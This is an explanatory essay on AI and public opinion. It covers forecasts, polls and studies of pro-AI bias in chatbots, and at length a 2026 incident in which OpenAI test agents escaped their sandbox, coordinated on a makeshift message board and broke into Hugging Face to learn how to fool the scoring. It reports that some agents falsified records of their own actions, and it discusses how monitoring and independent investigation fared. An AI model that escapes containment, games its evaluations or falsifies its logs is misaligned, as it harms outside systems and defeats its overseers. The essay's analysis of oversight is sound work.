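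Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his forecast of propaganda and a split internet had basically failed. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter might have completed the split, but many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo suggests that technology companies became less openly left-wing, which gave conservatives less reason to build their own internet. Collier adds that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give much the same answers to many controversial political questions. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, also lists AI propaganda among the things Kokotajlo's forecast got wrong.

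Kokotajlo was much more accurate about the technology. He expected useful AI assistants by 2026, and his forecast of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users turned out to be too low. The tools arrived, but either fewer people used them for propaganda than he had feared, or the propaganda had less effect. He remains very unsure which. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and he points out that a company trying to influence its users would avoid giving obviously different answers.

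Polls show more directly whether Americans have split over AI itself, and in 2025 Americans mostly had not. Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. They differed more in their trust in government, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively. In a Gallup survey the same year, large majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if the rules slowed development.

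People in both parties could therefore believe a warning about AI but still disagree about whether to let the current government act on it. Voters who are equally concerned may also be worried about different things, such as lost jobs or censorship. These surveys came before the most serious AI incident of 2026, so they can't show whether it brought the parties closer together or divided them.

### When the source is also the subject

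Homogenization makes mistakes about AI especially hard to notice. When people ask a chatbot whether AI is safe, some of their evidence comes from the system they are judging, which isn't true when they ask about tariffs. The same fault could make that system both dangerous and misleading about its safety.

Suppose a user is 80% sure that a chatbot is safe, and it tells her that it is. If a safe chatbot would say so 95% of the time and an unsafe one only 19% of the time, the answer is five times as likely if the chatbot is safe, and hearing it should make her 95% sure. But developers may have trained safe and unsafe chatbots to give the same reassuring answer. Like agreement from a flattering chatbot, that answer would be no evidence of safety, and she should still be 80% sure. The chatbot's accuracy on history or medicine doesn't change this, though it may lead her to trust the answer anyway.

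Commercial interest adds to the problem, because a company that sells AI gains if its chatbot plays down the case for restricting AI. In Kokotajlo's fictional story, some technology executives try to stop their chatbots from saying things that could encourage regulation. Asking a competitor's chatbot is only a partial remedy, because the competitor also sells AI. Its chatbot might reveal a rival's faults more readily than faults the whole industry shares.

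### Whether chatbots favour AI

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports that all 11 models it tested, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, rated AI more highly than the evidence justified. The researchers first gave the models 100 requests for five ranked recommendations, such as the best sectors to invest in right now. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. Nearly every list of subjects to study or businesses to start included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. These figures show how prominent AI is in the models' advice, but not whether the advice is biased, because there is no correct figure to compare them with.

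The second experiment used 2,004 American job records, half of them for AI jobs. The researchers matched the two halves by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, then asked the models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In 495 matched pairs, the researchers then swapped only the job titles. An AI-related title raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the recorded salaries for AI jobs were only 2.7% higher. The models therefore overestimated pay for AI jobs relative to the others by about 7% (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.07).

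These records are an imperfect benchmark because they give the "prevailing wage" (the usual pay for an occupation in an area), which may differ from what an employer offers a particular person. If employers pay AI specialists more than others in the same occupation, the models' higher estimates may be partly right.

A third experiment avoids this difficulty. Researchers asked models how many degrees and other credentials university and college programmes had awarded. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by an extra 28% compared with similar computing programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). However, when the researchers analysed the three years separately, the difference was statistically significant in only one.

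All 11 models erred in the same direction in both the salary and the degree experiments. Trabelsi and colleagues caution against counting this as 11 separate confirmations, because the models are not independent. That lack of independence is a reason to worry about homogenization, because a student who checked one chatbot's career advice with another would probably get the same exaggeration twice.

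The experiments have other limits. Questions about the "best" options "right now" make models more likely to recommend AI. The models also worked without web search and with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so a consumer chatbot might do better. Most importantly, the researchers didn't ask the models to judge a safety claim, and a model that overrates AI's importance could exaggerate its dangers as easily as its benefits.

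Trabelsi and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to that question. In a 2025 study, Bojic and colleagues found that language models express more positive attitudes than people do toward artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Laurito and colleagues found that models prefer text written by other models. This could matter if an official asked a chatbot to weigh a company's AI-written safety report against a letter from a human critic.

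The bias may also depend on how researchers test for it. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked models how much they trusted algorithms and human experts. They also showed the models examples of how each had performed and asked them to choose which to rely on. The biases were inconsistent, so a company could train a model to express caution about AI, and the model could still rely on AI too readily when it has to choose.

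### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. Some of the agents got out of the test environment, which OpenAI had mistakenly considered highly isolated. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Someone had seen the problem and reported it, but the response was inadequate.

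The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security data. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had broken in and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

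Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models shared a weakness that hindered an inquiry into AI, and using a different model got around it. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

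OpenAI did not realize for about a week that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). After an internal alert on July 19, OpenAI found evidence implicating its agents on July 20 and accepted responsibility the next day.

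OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to compare what they knew. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had found the activity internally, and also credited Hugging Face with detecting it. According to the later timeline, Hugging Face detected it at least three days before OpenAI did.

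### How independent the investigations were

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to examine what its agents had done. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

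OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. A company that believed OpenAI's July account might guard its answer keys better, which would do little to stop agents from tampering with the scoring.

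However, the investigators depended heavily on OpenAI. It chose the period they examined and supplied the records, which included about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they note. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

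The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. The agents under investigation could therefore have misled an analyst who relied only on those transcripts.

Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

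| Who investigated | Main evidence | How separate it was from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records from its own servers | Almost entirely separate |
| OpenAI | Its own monitoring and logs | Not separate |
| METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI | Separate judgment but OpenAI's evidence |
| State attorneys general | Documents from OpenAI | Separate legal powers but OpenAI's evidence |

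Hugging Face was the only investigator with direct evidence that did not come from OpenAI. The others could still disagree with OpenAI's interpretation, as METR and Redwood Research did, but they would have struggled to discover anything that OpenAI's files left out.

### The incidents nobody sees

The break-in became known because the agents attacked another company that was watching its own servers. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard of them. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. These reports show that the break-in was not unique, but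 known incidents can't show how often companies miss such behaviour.

Comparing two separate searches, as biologists do to count fish, could give an estimate of how many incidents remain undiscovered. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents in its logs, outside reviewers find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The reviewers found a quarter of the company's incidents. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, there would be 80 in total. The two lists together contain 50, so about 30 would remain undiscovered.

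The method works only if the two searches miss different things. If the company and the reviewers use the same AI model to read the logs, they may find mostly the same incidents. If 18 of the reviewers' 20 incidents were also on the company's list, the method would estimate a total of 44. The two lists together contain 42, so only about two incidents would seem to be missing, even if the model had missed dozens.

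The break-in was also an unusually easy mistake to confirm. Hugging Face had records of an intruder, and OpenAI accepted the blame within days, so people had little reason to argue about whether it had happened. There are no such records for a claim that a model might deceive its developers in the future. We also can't learn from the incident how chatbots affect public opinion about AI, because security staff discovered it and the two companies announced it.

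### Who would hear the alarm

The case for preferring fragmentation is that people can return to evidence they once rejected. If one camp finds signs that a system is dangerous and the other refuses to listen, the findings still exist, and people may look at them again after an accident or a company's admission. If everyone accepts the same reassuring answer, nobody collects the findings. Rival camps also have a motive to look for faults in each other's chatbots. This matters more for AI than for tariffs, because a chatbot that gives everyone false reassurance about AI may itself be the system that needs checking.

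But having separate evidence is different from disagreeing. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it kept its own server records, not because of its staff's politics. A society could pay for separate monitoring without dividing the public into camps, and still get most of the benefit claimed for fragmentation.

The case for a shared picture of AI is that people need one to recognize a serious warning. Suppose AI agents escape in 2% of a company's tests, and a critic reports 90% of those escapes. If she also wrongly reports an escape in 10% of the harmless tests, only about 16% of her reports are true, and people will reasonably learn to ignore her. If she wrongly reports only 1% of them, about 65% of her reports are true. When people share a mostly accurate idea of how AI systems normally behave, critics raise fewer false alarms, and the public can reject the remaining ones before they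 spread. A credible warning can then win support from both parties. Countries may also need to agree on a response, perhaps quickly, and distrust between them would cause delays.

A shared view that is mostly accurate offers little protection if it is wrong about AI. People could be well informed about medicine, history and the economy and still dismiss a true warning about the AI they learned from.

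Which argument is stronger depends on the danger. If AI puts many people out of work, they will notice without an investigation, and the harder task will be agreeing on a response, which would be easier with a shared understanding of the situation. If a system behaves well only when its developers are watching, the main difficulty is finding the problem, and a society would do better with investigators who don't depend on the system or its maker for their evidence.
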